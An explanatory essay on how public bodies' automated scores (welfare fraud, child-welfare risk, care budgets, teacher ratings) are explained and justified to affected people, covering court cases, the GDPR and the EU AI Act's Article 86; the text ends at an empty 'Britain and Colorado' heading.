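# Explaining automated public-sector scores to the people they affect

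## How public bodies use scores, and where explanation comes in

A public-sector score is a number that a public body computes from a person's data and uses to classify, rank or select that person. Welfare agencies use scores to choose which claims to inspect, child-protection offices use them to rate the danger to a child, and cities use them to assign school places. The affected person, whom the score and the decision concern, may never see the number. Lawmakers increasingly require public bodies to give this person an explanation, usually after the decision.

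Reviews of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, will cover millions of claimants over the coming years (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, 2026). By November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to pick claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The explanation an agency can give someone it has picked depends on the kind of system that produced the score and on what happened between the first record and the letter that person receives.

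### Three kinds of system

Rule engines test eligibility by checking each applicant against the conditions of a benefit, which programmers have written into the software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) counts California's benefits platform CalWIN among these systems. Spain's BOSCO program, which checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity, is another. The reasoning behind a decision can be short. A notice reproduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) ended the food benefits of a one-person household in San Diego County because "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". The recipient can check both the income figure and the limit, which is set by law.

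Public bodies use ranking and matching systems to allocate things that are in short supply. Stockholm gives priority in preschool classes to children who have a sibling at the school and live within two kilometres' walk of it. If there are more such children than places, the city's *Rules for decision on school placement* add a second criterion, relative proximity, which the city calculates from the distance between home and school. The result therefore also depends on other families. A child who would get a place one year might not get one the next, even with the same address and sibling, because more children with siblings at the school applied.

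Predictive risk scores estimate something that nobody yet knows. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Its developers fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for estimating probabilities, to historical child-welfare records. Fraud scores are also predictive, including the one that the French family-benefits office applies to its beneficiaries. Unlike a finding that someone's income is over a legal limit, a high risk score shows only that the person's record resembles those of people who had problems in the past.

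### From the record to the appeal

A scored decision passes through several stages: records, inputs, a formula or trained model, a number, a threshold, an official, a decision, a letter and, sometimes, an appeal. Things can go wrong or become hidden at any stage. One British case involves most of these stages. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit, broadly to UK residents only. In 2024 it began using Home Office travel data to look for claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reconstructed what followed in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

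The records were less reliable than they seemed. Airline data show that a passenger intended to travel, so someone who cancels may still be recorded as having left. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border from Ireland appeared never to have returned. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family that booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023, could not go because of a serious illness, and received a letter two years later. By then the search had grown from the previous 12 months to the previous five years, so the old booking could still count against them.

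Somebody then has to turn records into inputs, the handful of facts that enter the calculation, which involves judgements that are invisible in the final number. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes how an algorithm at Austria's employment service sorted unemployed people into three tiers, using inputs that included gender and care obligations. Leaving such inputs out does not guarantee equal treatment. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it may exclude women who have been on maternity leave.

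The formula can be out of date. In 2022 a change in Australian law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which requires job seekers to attend appointments and interviews in return for income support. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the agencies did not update the software to match. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the software continued to cancel payments without the oversight that the law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found the cancellations unlawful, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that they affected 1,009 people.

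An investigator could read the Australian rules, but the Dutch government's welfare-fraud system, SyRI, was much less open to scrutiny. A government bureau replaced names and addresses in the data with codes, compared the records with a set of risk indicators, and sent suspicious cases to the ministry. The public saw only a few sample indicators, such as two people who live together but report different addresses. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the risk model in use and the method of examination stayed secret. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled SyRI unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

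A formula or model produces a single number, which omits much of the information behind it. In Allegheny, two families can both score 15 for quite different reasons, and a caseworker who sees only the score cannot tell which reasons apply. The agency must also set a threshold. HMRC's pilot set it at an absence of more than 12 weeks. A threshold can reflect the size of the workforce as much as anything about claimants. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it capped new cases at 50 a week, and later at 100. Wherever an agency can handle only a limited number of cases, the same record may fall on either side of the threshold depending on how many staff are free.

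An official may then look at the case. The decision is assisted if the official makes it with the score or a recommendation in view, and solely automated if no human has a meaningful part in it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind a decision is. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that the DWP told MPs its staff had, over three years, reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests for advance payments that a machine-learning model had rated as high-risk. To judge how independently the staff decided, one would also need to know how many high-risk requests they approved. Official wording also needs careful reading. In a written answer of October 2026, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP denied using AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That denial is compatible with a model picking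 claims for an accuracy review and an official deciding what happens next.

In HMRC's pilot, a human check cleared 12% of the matches before anyone wrote to the family. Experienced staff looked at payroll records for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK. For the wider rollout in 2025, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process.

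HMRC made this worse by suspending payment as soon as it opened an enquiry and leaving claimants to prove their residence afterwards. It opened 23,794 enquiries. The National Audit Office estimated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases it investigated as ineligible, while 59% either proved eligible or dropped out because of payroll evidence. In the pilot, 54% had been ineligible. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, most families in the rollout lost their payments for a time without HMRC ever establishing that they were ineligible.

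For most affected people, the letter is the first sign that any of this has happened. *You reap what you code* (2023), a study of Universal Credit by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), argues that claimants need to know both the rules and how officials applied them in their own case to tell whether and how to challenge a decision. Letters often fall short of this. HMRC sent claimants who had travelled within the European Economic Area 14 pages with over 70 questions. Some Universal Credit claimants were instead told too little. Stevens's *Risky business* reports that the MP Kate Osamor heard from 29 constituents whose payments the DWP had suspended indefinitely, giving hardly any reason beyond a suspicion of fraud.

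An appeal should catch what the earlier stages missed, if people can work out how to make one. Universal Credit claimants deal with the DWP through an online journal, and CPAG found that the journal had no specific function for marking a message as a request to revise a decision. Access to evidence may matter too. In a table of benefits cases, *Beyond Explanation* (2026) records that the challengers in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, about Medicaid in Idaho, got full access to the evidence and succeeded, while a challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system failed after the challengers got no access. But California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits even though the challengers had no access to the evidence.

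### An invented household

A small example makes it easier to say what an explanation could contain. The household, the agency and all the figures are invented.

The household receives a benefit. The agency that pays it wants to find files with incorrect payments, and for each file it asks three questions, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. A is 1 if the household had three or more income changes in a year, B is 1 if it receives a housing supplement, and C is 1 if it has recently moved. The agency then computes

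z = −3.0 + 1.2A + 0.9B + 0.6C

and converts z into a probability p with the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated chance that an inspection will find an incorrect payment. The weights 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 come from the results of past inspections. A file with three zeros has z = −3.0 and p of about 0.05. The agency inspects every file with p above 0.35.

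This household has had a year of irregular work, gets the supplement and has just changed address, so A = B = C = 1. That gives z = −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 = −0.3, and p = 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or about 0.43. The agency therefore inspects the household, although it has no evidence of a mistake in this file. If the estimate is sound, about 57 of every 100 households with the same score have no mistakes in their files.

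### What an explanation can be about

The agency could publish its formula and threshold, the purpose of the inspections and the origin of the weights. That would be a system-level explanation, an account of how the system works in general. Or it could write to the household that all three inputs were 1 and that the resulting probability, 0.43, was above the threshold. That would be a case-level explanation, an account of how one person's result came about. Computer scientists call the first global and the second local. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) explains that a European Commission expert group wants affected people to have both, and that the group's idea of a global explanation includes the reasons for deploying the system at all. The paper adds that many policy texts that call for explanations don't specify which kind an agency must provide, or whether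 it must do so before or after the decision.

Before an agency scores anyone, it can explain only the system, because there are no results yet. Once it has a person's score, it can explain their case, even if it hasn't made a decision. HMRC now gives Child Benefit claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payment, so a family can point out a cancelled flight while they are still receiving the money.

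The type of model also matters. The household's formula is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for its own working to serve as the explanation. Anyone can see that the income changes added 1.2 and the move 0.6, and can redo the sum with a calculator. Rystrøm and colleagues call such systems glass-box and place the Allegheny tool among them, but they warn that a regression with thousands of variables can be open to inspection and still be too complex for a person to follow. Even a short formula doesn't show the household why the housing supplement adds 0.9. If inspectors in earlier years checked people with the supplement more closely, they will have found more errors among them, and part of the 0.9 may reflect those closer checks.

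Even experts cannot follow the logic learned by a black-box model, such as a deep neural network. An agency that uses one has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output produced afterwards, often by applying a separate method to the model. The method might divide the score among the inputs or identify a change in the data that would have altered the result. Rystrøm and colleagues describe such explanations as local approximations. The household could therefore receive a plausible account of its score of 0.43 that differs from how the model produced it.

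The members of the household would probably ask their questions in their own words. Does the agency think we cheated? Which three income changes did it count, and what if one was only an employer correcting a payslip? Why should it matter that we moved? Did anyone read our file before choosing us, or did the computer choose? Will our payments stop during the inspection? Would we have been left alone if we had moved a few months later? Who do we write to if the agency got something wrong? If the chatbot on its website gives us a reason, can we hold the agency to it?

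## Explaining a decision and justifying it

When the agency tells the household about the inspection, the household may want to know what caused this result and what entitles the agency to act on it. The data and the formula caused the result, but to act on it the agency needs a justification, meaning the facts and legal grounds that make a decision lawful.

The cause of the inspection is easy to find from the formula. Without the housing supplement, z would have been −1.2 instead of −0.3, and p would have been 0.23 instead of 0.43. That is below the threshold of 0.35, so the agency would not have inspected the household. Removing either the recent move (p = 0.29) or the income changes (p = 0.18) would also have prevented the inspection. But none of these facts is a legal ground for reducing a benefit. The household is entitled to the supplement, and people are allowed to move house. Suppose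 the inspector finds a month of wages that the household never reported, and the agency cuts the payment. The ground for the cut is the unreported wages, together with the rule that counts wages as income. The ground would be the same if the agency had picked the file by lottery.

The choice of file is harder to separate from the score. The agency has the legal power to inspect every household on its books, so that power doesn't explain why it picked this one and not a neighbour. A truthful explanation has to mention the score. Some public bodies also base the decision itself on a score, for instance when a formula sets the size of a care budget. Their justification then has to include some account of the calculation, and American courts have had to decide how much.

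### The duty to give reasons

Administrative law dealt with justification long before agencies had computers, mostly by requiring public bodies to give reasons. The right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". As written, the article covers the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies, so a benefits office in Lyon or Leipzig has a duty to give reasons mainly under national law.

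Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 is more specific. Under section 39, an authority that issues a written decision must state the main factual and legal reasons for it. If the authority had discretion, it should also state the considerations that guided its use of that discretion. However, an authority that issues decisions with automatic equipment may leave out the reasons unless the circumstances of the individual case call for them. Germany's social-benefits code contains a parallel rule.

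English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and judges have worked out what counts as adequate. The case usually cited is *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning case. Lord Brown said that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, so that a reader can understand why the decision-maker reached the result and how they resolved the main disputed issues. Reasons can be brief and need not cover every consideration, but they must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker got the law wrong. A challenger must also show that the inadequate reasons caused them real prejudice. This standard suits an appeal decision better than a first letter, because the household can hardly dispute anything until it knows what the agency has counted.

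In the United States the duty comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Recipients were entitled to a notice with reasons, and the deciding official had to state the reasons and evidence behind the decision. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) then made the required procedure depend on the situation, and the Court did not require a hearing before disability benefits were cut off. Judges weigh the person's interest, the government's interest (including cost), the value of further safeguards, and the risk of a mistaken loss. A formula's error rate bears directly on that risk.

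In addition to these duties, newer European rules include a right to information about the logic involved in some automated decisions. These rules don't fully settle how an authority should give reasons when its model is opaque. Mir (2024), in *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, counts this among the problems the EU's AI Act does not directly address.

### What American courts found missing

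Idaho sets an annual budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who receives care at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. An assessor records the person's needs, and software converts each entry into a dollar amount. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the US District Court for the District of Idaho described the budget of a participant called K.C. The software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments. The state attached the worksheet to the budget notice, so participants could see much of how their figure was calculated, item by item. The courts still found the notice inadequate. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the notice failed to specify why budgets had decreased, which left people unable to prepare a response.

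The district court was more exact when it rejected the state's third draft of the notice. That draft let the assessor tick a box to show that she had "observed or verified" a change. If she had seen that a man could now dress with less help, and wrote that down, he would know what to dispute. But if she relied on someone else's remark and only ticked the box, he would not know why she thought he needed less help. The court wanted a separate line for explaining how she had verified the change. Participants lacked the evidence behind an input, which more detail about the formula would not have given them.

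The appeal process had gaps too. Managers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. The state also barred people from using the assessor's scoring booklet at hearings, because a publisher owned the copyright. The court ordered the state to draw up plans to define the phrase, let participants see and use the relevant pages, and make sure each participant had a suitable representative.

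The court also ordered the state to improve and test the software. The state had built its tool from 733 usable records out of an original 3,512, and its own staff estimated that 10 to 15% of participants got too little. When officials still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of them. The court held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process, and a better notice could not have fixed that.

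By 2023 Idaho was planning to switch to another tool and proposed notices that would include every rating, the scoring key and the steps of the calculation. The new tool's publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual under any circumstances. In *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, the US District Court for the District of Idaho declined to block access to the manual, because a person might need information in it to challenge a reduction.

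The Houston school district had a more basic problem, since nobody outside a private company could check its scores. From 2011 to 2015 it rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results grew compared with the state average. The company, SAS, kept the software that calculated the ratings secret even from the district. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that a teacher facing dismissal has a right to know the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. Houston gave teachers only a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. Teachers could not recompute a score from this information, and their expert could not do so even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. One wrong score could also alter everybody else's, so a teacher would have needed the data behind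 all the scores to be sure of her own.

The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not get their urine samples retested. A description of the laboratory's general methods did not satisfy due process in that case, and a system-level explanation did not satisfy it in Houston. But the teachers' right covered only whether SAS had applied its own formula properly to the right data. The district won on the separate question of whether the formula measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use crude methods as long as they are rational.

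Only the teachers' claim about procedure survived, and it was settled before trial in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss a teacher based on a score that the teacher could not independently test or challenge, though SAS could keep its trade secrets. *Federal Suit Settlement* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduces the union's announcement.

In 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. The claimants alleged that their hours fell by an average of 43% after the switch from nurses' assessments, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for one claimant, Ethel Jacobs, on inadequate notice, but against her on the claim that the state had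 no ascertainable standards. The two complaints are separate because an agency may have a definite standard and still fail to tell a person properly how it was applied to her.

A state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the algorithm altogether in May 2018. He found that the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rules that allowed it, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that senior officials had testified that they did not understand the 16-page algorithm. Even if they had understood it and had accurately explained to each person how it produced her hours, the decision would still have had no valid rule behind it. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative body approved it the same week. This changed the legal position,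 although the calculation need not have changed.

### Checking the reasons in 50 food-benefit notices

Courts review only the notices that someone has the means to challenge. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tried to automate part of the check for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-benefit program. Their worked example is the San Diego notice about excess income quoted earlier. They tested whether the stated reason and the outcome were compatible under the law, without examining how the county's software had reached its result.

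They began with the state's published eligibility rules, split them into single provisions and built a fixed vocabulary of terms such as gross income and household size. OpenAI's o1, a language model, translated each provision into a logical formula, which they stored with its legal citation. The provision for the San Diego case became:

GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize) → not Eligible

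The notices came from a public registry of appeal decisions. The researchers chose 50 cases, ten for each of five kinds of eligibility condition. They had no access to the original files, so they reconstructed the county's reason, the outcome and the facts from each appeal decision. The same language model translated the reason into the same vocabulary. The man in San Diego had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. His total of $2,678.41 was above the $2,082 limit used in the test.

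Finally, the researchers gave the rules, facts, reason and outcome to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If they can, the reason is compatible with the outcome. If they cannot, the solver returns a small set of conflicting statements and the legal provisions involved.

To obtain notices that ought to fail, the researchers kept each reason and reversed the outcome. The San Diego man thus became eligible because his income was too high. This gave them 50 original notices and 50 reversed ones:

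| Condition | Original notices accepted | Reversed notices rejected | F1 for naming the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.83 |
| Residency | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Resources | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 |
| Student status | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.64 |
| Income | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.51 |

That makes two errors in 100, both on student status, though the paper gives the overall accuracy as 0.977. The solver was worse at naming the provision at fault. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that falls when the solver misses the right provision or adds wrong ones. The paper reports that the solver consistently included the right provision. If so, the score of 0.51 in the income cases means that a lawyer would get a short list in which roughly two out of three provisions were wrong.

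The experiment doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the findings reveal legal violations in explanations that look complete to human readers. The researchers made the failing notices themselves, and most readers would notice that the stated reason supported the opposite outcome. Of the 50 notices that counties had actually sent, 49 passed. This doesn't show that California's notices are generally sound, because the test used cases that depended on a single provision, while real decisions often combine several provisions with an official's discretion.

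Checking that a reason is compatible with the law is also a weaker test than checking that the law supports it. Suppose the agency stopped the invented household's benefit and gave the recent move as its reason. Moving house is no ground for stopping the benefit, but the law may not contradict the agency's statement. The solver could then accept the letter, unless the encoded rules also specify when the agency must pay. The experiment included no irrelevant reasons of this kind.

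A legally sound reason can still fail to address the point in dispute. At his hearing, the San Diego man accepted the amounts but complained that somebody had told him unemployment benefit would not count as income. The reason quoted from his notice passed the solver's test but doesn't mention unemployment benefit. An appeal decision with the same omission would have trouble meeting the English standard, which requires reasons to deal with the main disputed issues.

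Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla point out that a decision can be correct even if the reason given for it is bad. A county might correctly end a claimant's benefits because she has left California, but send a defective notice saying that she earns too much. Legal systems differ on what should happen next. In England, she would have to show that the poor reasons had harmed her. In Idaho, the court restored participants' earlier budgets and stopped the state from reducing them until it had an adequate notice.

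### Justification in place of technical explanation

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla consider an interpretable system necessary but not sufficient for accountability. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) is more hostile to technical explanation. He argues that when a bank refuses credit based on a score, for example, the customer should get a legal justification. He would still keep the technical methods as material from which a person writes the reasons.

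Górski starts by arguing that engineers designed these methods for developers. Feature attributions, for example, divide a score among its inputs, which helps developers find bugs and improve their models. A rejected customer needs information she can use to improve her position or dispute the decision. A table of weights rarely provides it, and neither does a bare statement that the bank used AI. In earlier research that he cites, Górski and a colleague showed lawyers passages in which software had marked the words that counted most towards its classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and arguments, were unsure what to make of the markings.

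Górski then borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. A judge may reach a verdict through intuition or bias, but people expect the judge to justify it with the facts, the relevant law, and an argument connecting them that a supervisory body can check. They don't expect a record of which neurons fired. Górski also compares a score to expert testimony. A court can't justify its judgment merely by reporting that an expert has decided, and he thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision merely by citing a score.

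The argument is in one respect stronger for public bodies than for banks, because an agency needs a legal ground for what it does to a claimant, while a bank may turn a customer away for commercial reasons. Idaho's notices also support his argument, since people received the calculation and still couldn't tell what to challenge. But part of his evidence is about how explanations are presented. Someone baffled by highlighted text might easily understand three yes-or-no questions and a sum.

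A more serious problem is that a justification can be legally sound and still hide what drove the outcome. The comparison with judges shows this, because bias may decide a case while the judgment cites only statutes. People tolerate this partly because nobody can inspect a judge's mind. But an agency can open its formula to inspection, or at least record the inputs, the score and the threshold. If it treats the score as if it were as inaccessible as a judge's private thoughts, it discards evidence it has.

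This evidence matters because the lawfulness of a decision often depends on its real cause. An agency that picks households for inspection because of their ethnic origin discriminates against them, even if it has the power to inspect every household. The German statute addresses this concern by requiring the authority to give the considerations that actually moved it. Suppose that the weight of 0.9 on the housing supplement partly stands in for ethnic origin. A letter that cites the power to inspect would be legally correct but would not reveal this to the household. To find out, somebody would have to examine the inputs, the weights and the past inspections used to set the weights.

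A similar issue arose in Houston, where the school district argued that a teacher's score was only one factor, which a hearing officer might or might not consider. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas did not accept this. The school district had set a goal of removing 85% of the teachers whose scores marked them as ineffective, and it had added low scores to its official grounds for not renewing a contract. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to match their ratings of classroom teaching to the scores. The school district denied this, and the court found that the evidence left a genuine dispute. If the teachers were right, a dismissal letter could have cited poor classroom teaching as a seemingly independent ground when the score had also determined that rating.

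Górski suggests that a language model could draft the letter justifying a decision from the case file and the output of the technical methods. He warns that the draft may seem convincing and contain false information, and he is working on a layer of logical rules to support the model. Such rules, like the solver for CalFresh, could check whether a reason fits the law, but not whether the agency acted on that reason. Somebody would have to check that by comparing the letter with the record of the score, which is harder if the scoring model is a black box.

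## Which decisions must be explained

The general duties to give reasons apply to an official's decision whether or not a computer helped make it. Newer rights to an explanation of the computer's part are narrower and depend on how large that part was and how seriously the result affects the person, so two people with the same score can have different rights.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

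Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will normally need such a law. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes the law may authorise.

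The right to information largely depends on the same test. Organisations must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, "at least" in the cases that Article 22 covers. The words "at least" leave room for a wider duty, but a claimant outside Article 22 has a much weaker case. Recital 71 also lists a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but this right is missing from Article 22, and recitals are not binding on their own.

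The GDPR does not define "decision", though recital 71 says that it may include a "measure". A decision can be solely automated even when a person handles it. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that human involvement counts only if the person has both the training and the authority to depart from the computer's suggestion. On a common view, however, a decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR if an official really examines each case, even if she tends to trust the computer too much.

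A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or obligations, as the refusal of a statutory benefit does. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, notes that legal writers mostly work out what the phrase means case by case.

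### How a score became a decision

These definitions are hard to apply when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

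If that was right, nobody had to give her the missing information, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The administrative court in Wiesbaden pointed out this gap when it referred the case. The CJEU held that the automated calculation of the score was itself an automated individual decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The duty to give information therefore covered the score, and the CJEU explained what that duty requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

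The ruling depended on how lenders behaved. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, quotes a passage saying that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the legal reasoning that organisations could circumvent Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. The constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU took its description of lenders' behaviour from the Wiesbaden court. Anyone applying the ruling to another score will therefore need evidence of how that score is used.

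It isn't certain how far the ruling extends to a public body that calculates and uses its own scores. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, reads the ruling broadly, as covering any fully automated part of a decision that plays a determining role. But the ruling's terms concern a credit agency and an outside lender. A public body that calculates and uses the score itself has all the information, so the gap that worried the Wiesbaden court doesn't arise. There is still a risk of circumvention, because the body could have an official sign off on the score before the letter goes out. Both problems would arise, as they did with SCHUFA, if a national bureau scored claimants for local welfare offices.

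### The conditions of Article 86

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives affected persons a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision doesn't have to be solely automated. The European Parliament added the article during the negotiations, and neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's first position had anything like it. Wendehorst and Dorffner trace it at least indirectly to proposals in an earlier report by Wendehorst, so they are not neutral about it.

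The deployer must give this explanation. A deployer is anyone, including a public authority, who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. In the example of the invented household, the agency would be the deployer even if it had bought its model from a company.

The agency's software must also count as AI. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A European equivalent of CalWIN, the Californian rule engine, would probably fall outside the definition, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply. The formula that scored the household is harder to classify. Its weights come from the results of past inspections, which looks like inference, but Commission guidelines of February 2025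 treat some uses of logistic regression as basic data processing. The agency could therefore argue that its formula is too simple for Article 86 to cover the score.

Next, the system must be a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 86 excludes only the entry on safety components in critical infrastructure. The agency might argue that its model only selects files and doesn't assess anyone's entitlement. The household could reply that a search for incorrect payments is a search for people who were not entitled to them. It could add that the Act exempts financial fraud detection from the entry on credit scoring but not from the entry on benefits. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026,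 and the final version is due by August 2027.

Even a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for an assessment. AlgoSoc fears that operators will use this exemption to avoid the Act. The danger may be smaller than it seems for scores about individuals, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, as Nizioł points out. The household's score fits the GDPR's definition of profiling because it uses personal data to predict something about the household's members.

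Lawyers also disagree about whether the exemption limits Article 86. Most commentators think it does. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree where the system falls outside the high-risk category from the provider onwards, but not where an agency claims that its own use of a high-risk system was harmless, since the agency could then avoid explaining anything by making that claim.

The hardest condition is that the agency must have taken the decision "on the basis of the output". Nizioł reads these words as covering both automated and assisted decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use of the system that by its nature can materially influence the result. They reason that lawmakers must have meant to add something to Article 22, especially after SCHUFA had widened it. But Recital 171 is narrower, referring to decisions based mainly on the output. The article's wording carries more weight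 than the recital's, but an agency whose officials treat the score as one consideration among many can still reasonably argue that it need not explain the decision.

The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Nizioł stresses that the affected person judges the harm, and concludes that the right could apply to almost every decision made with a high-risk system. This conclusion probably goes too far, because a person's view cannot make a trivial effect significant.

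Finally, EU law, or national law that complies with it, can restrict the right, which matters for fraud detection because agencies often want to keep their methods secret. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a household that can get the explanation under the GDPR must use the GDPR. Because a national duty to give reasons is not EU law, it does not displace Article 86.

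### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone many of the rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Under the amended dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept the general date of 2 August 2026, and the Commission's consolidated version shows no change to the article's wording. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, gave the same starting date before the amendment. Taken alone, Article 86 therefore already applies.

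This may not help the household much. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. An agency can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027 and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. The household could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. It could also cite recital 40, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The recital justifies the delay by the lack of standards, guidance and authorities, but an agency hardly needs a technical standard to explain a decision.

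Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. Under its new wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, if a high-risk system was in service before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Every system an agency is using in December 2026 belongs to this group. Even without such changes, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a date also given in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

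Recital 39 describes this grace period in terms of product requirements and certification, so a claimant could argue that lawmakers did not mean it to suspend an individual right. But Article 111(2) refers to "this Regulation" as a whole and makes no exception for Article 86. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't settle the question, because it gives December 2027 as the date for the Annex III rules without mentioning Article 86. A household could cite Article 86 in a request today, but the agency would have good grounds for refusing, possibly until August 2030.

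### Britain and Colorado

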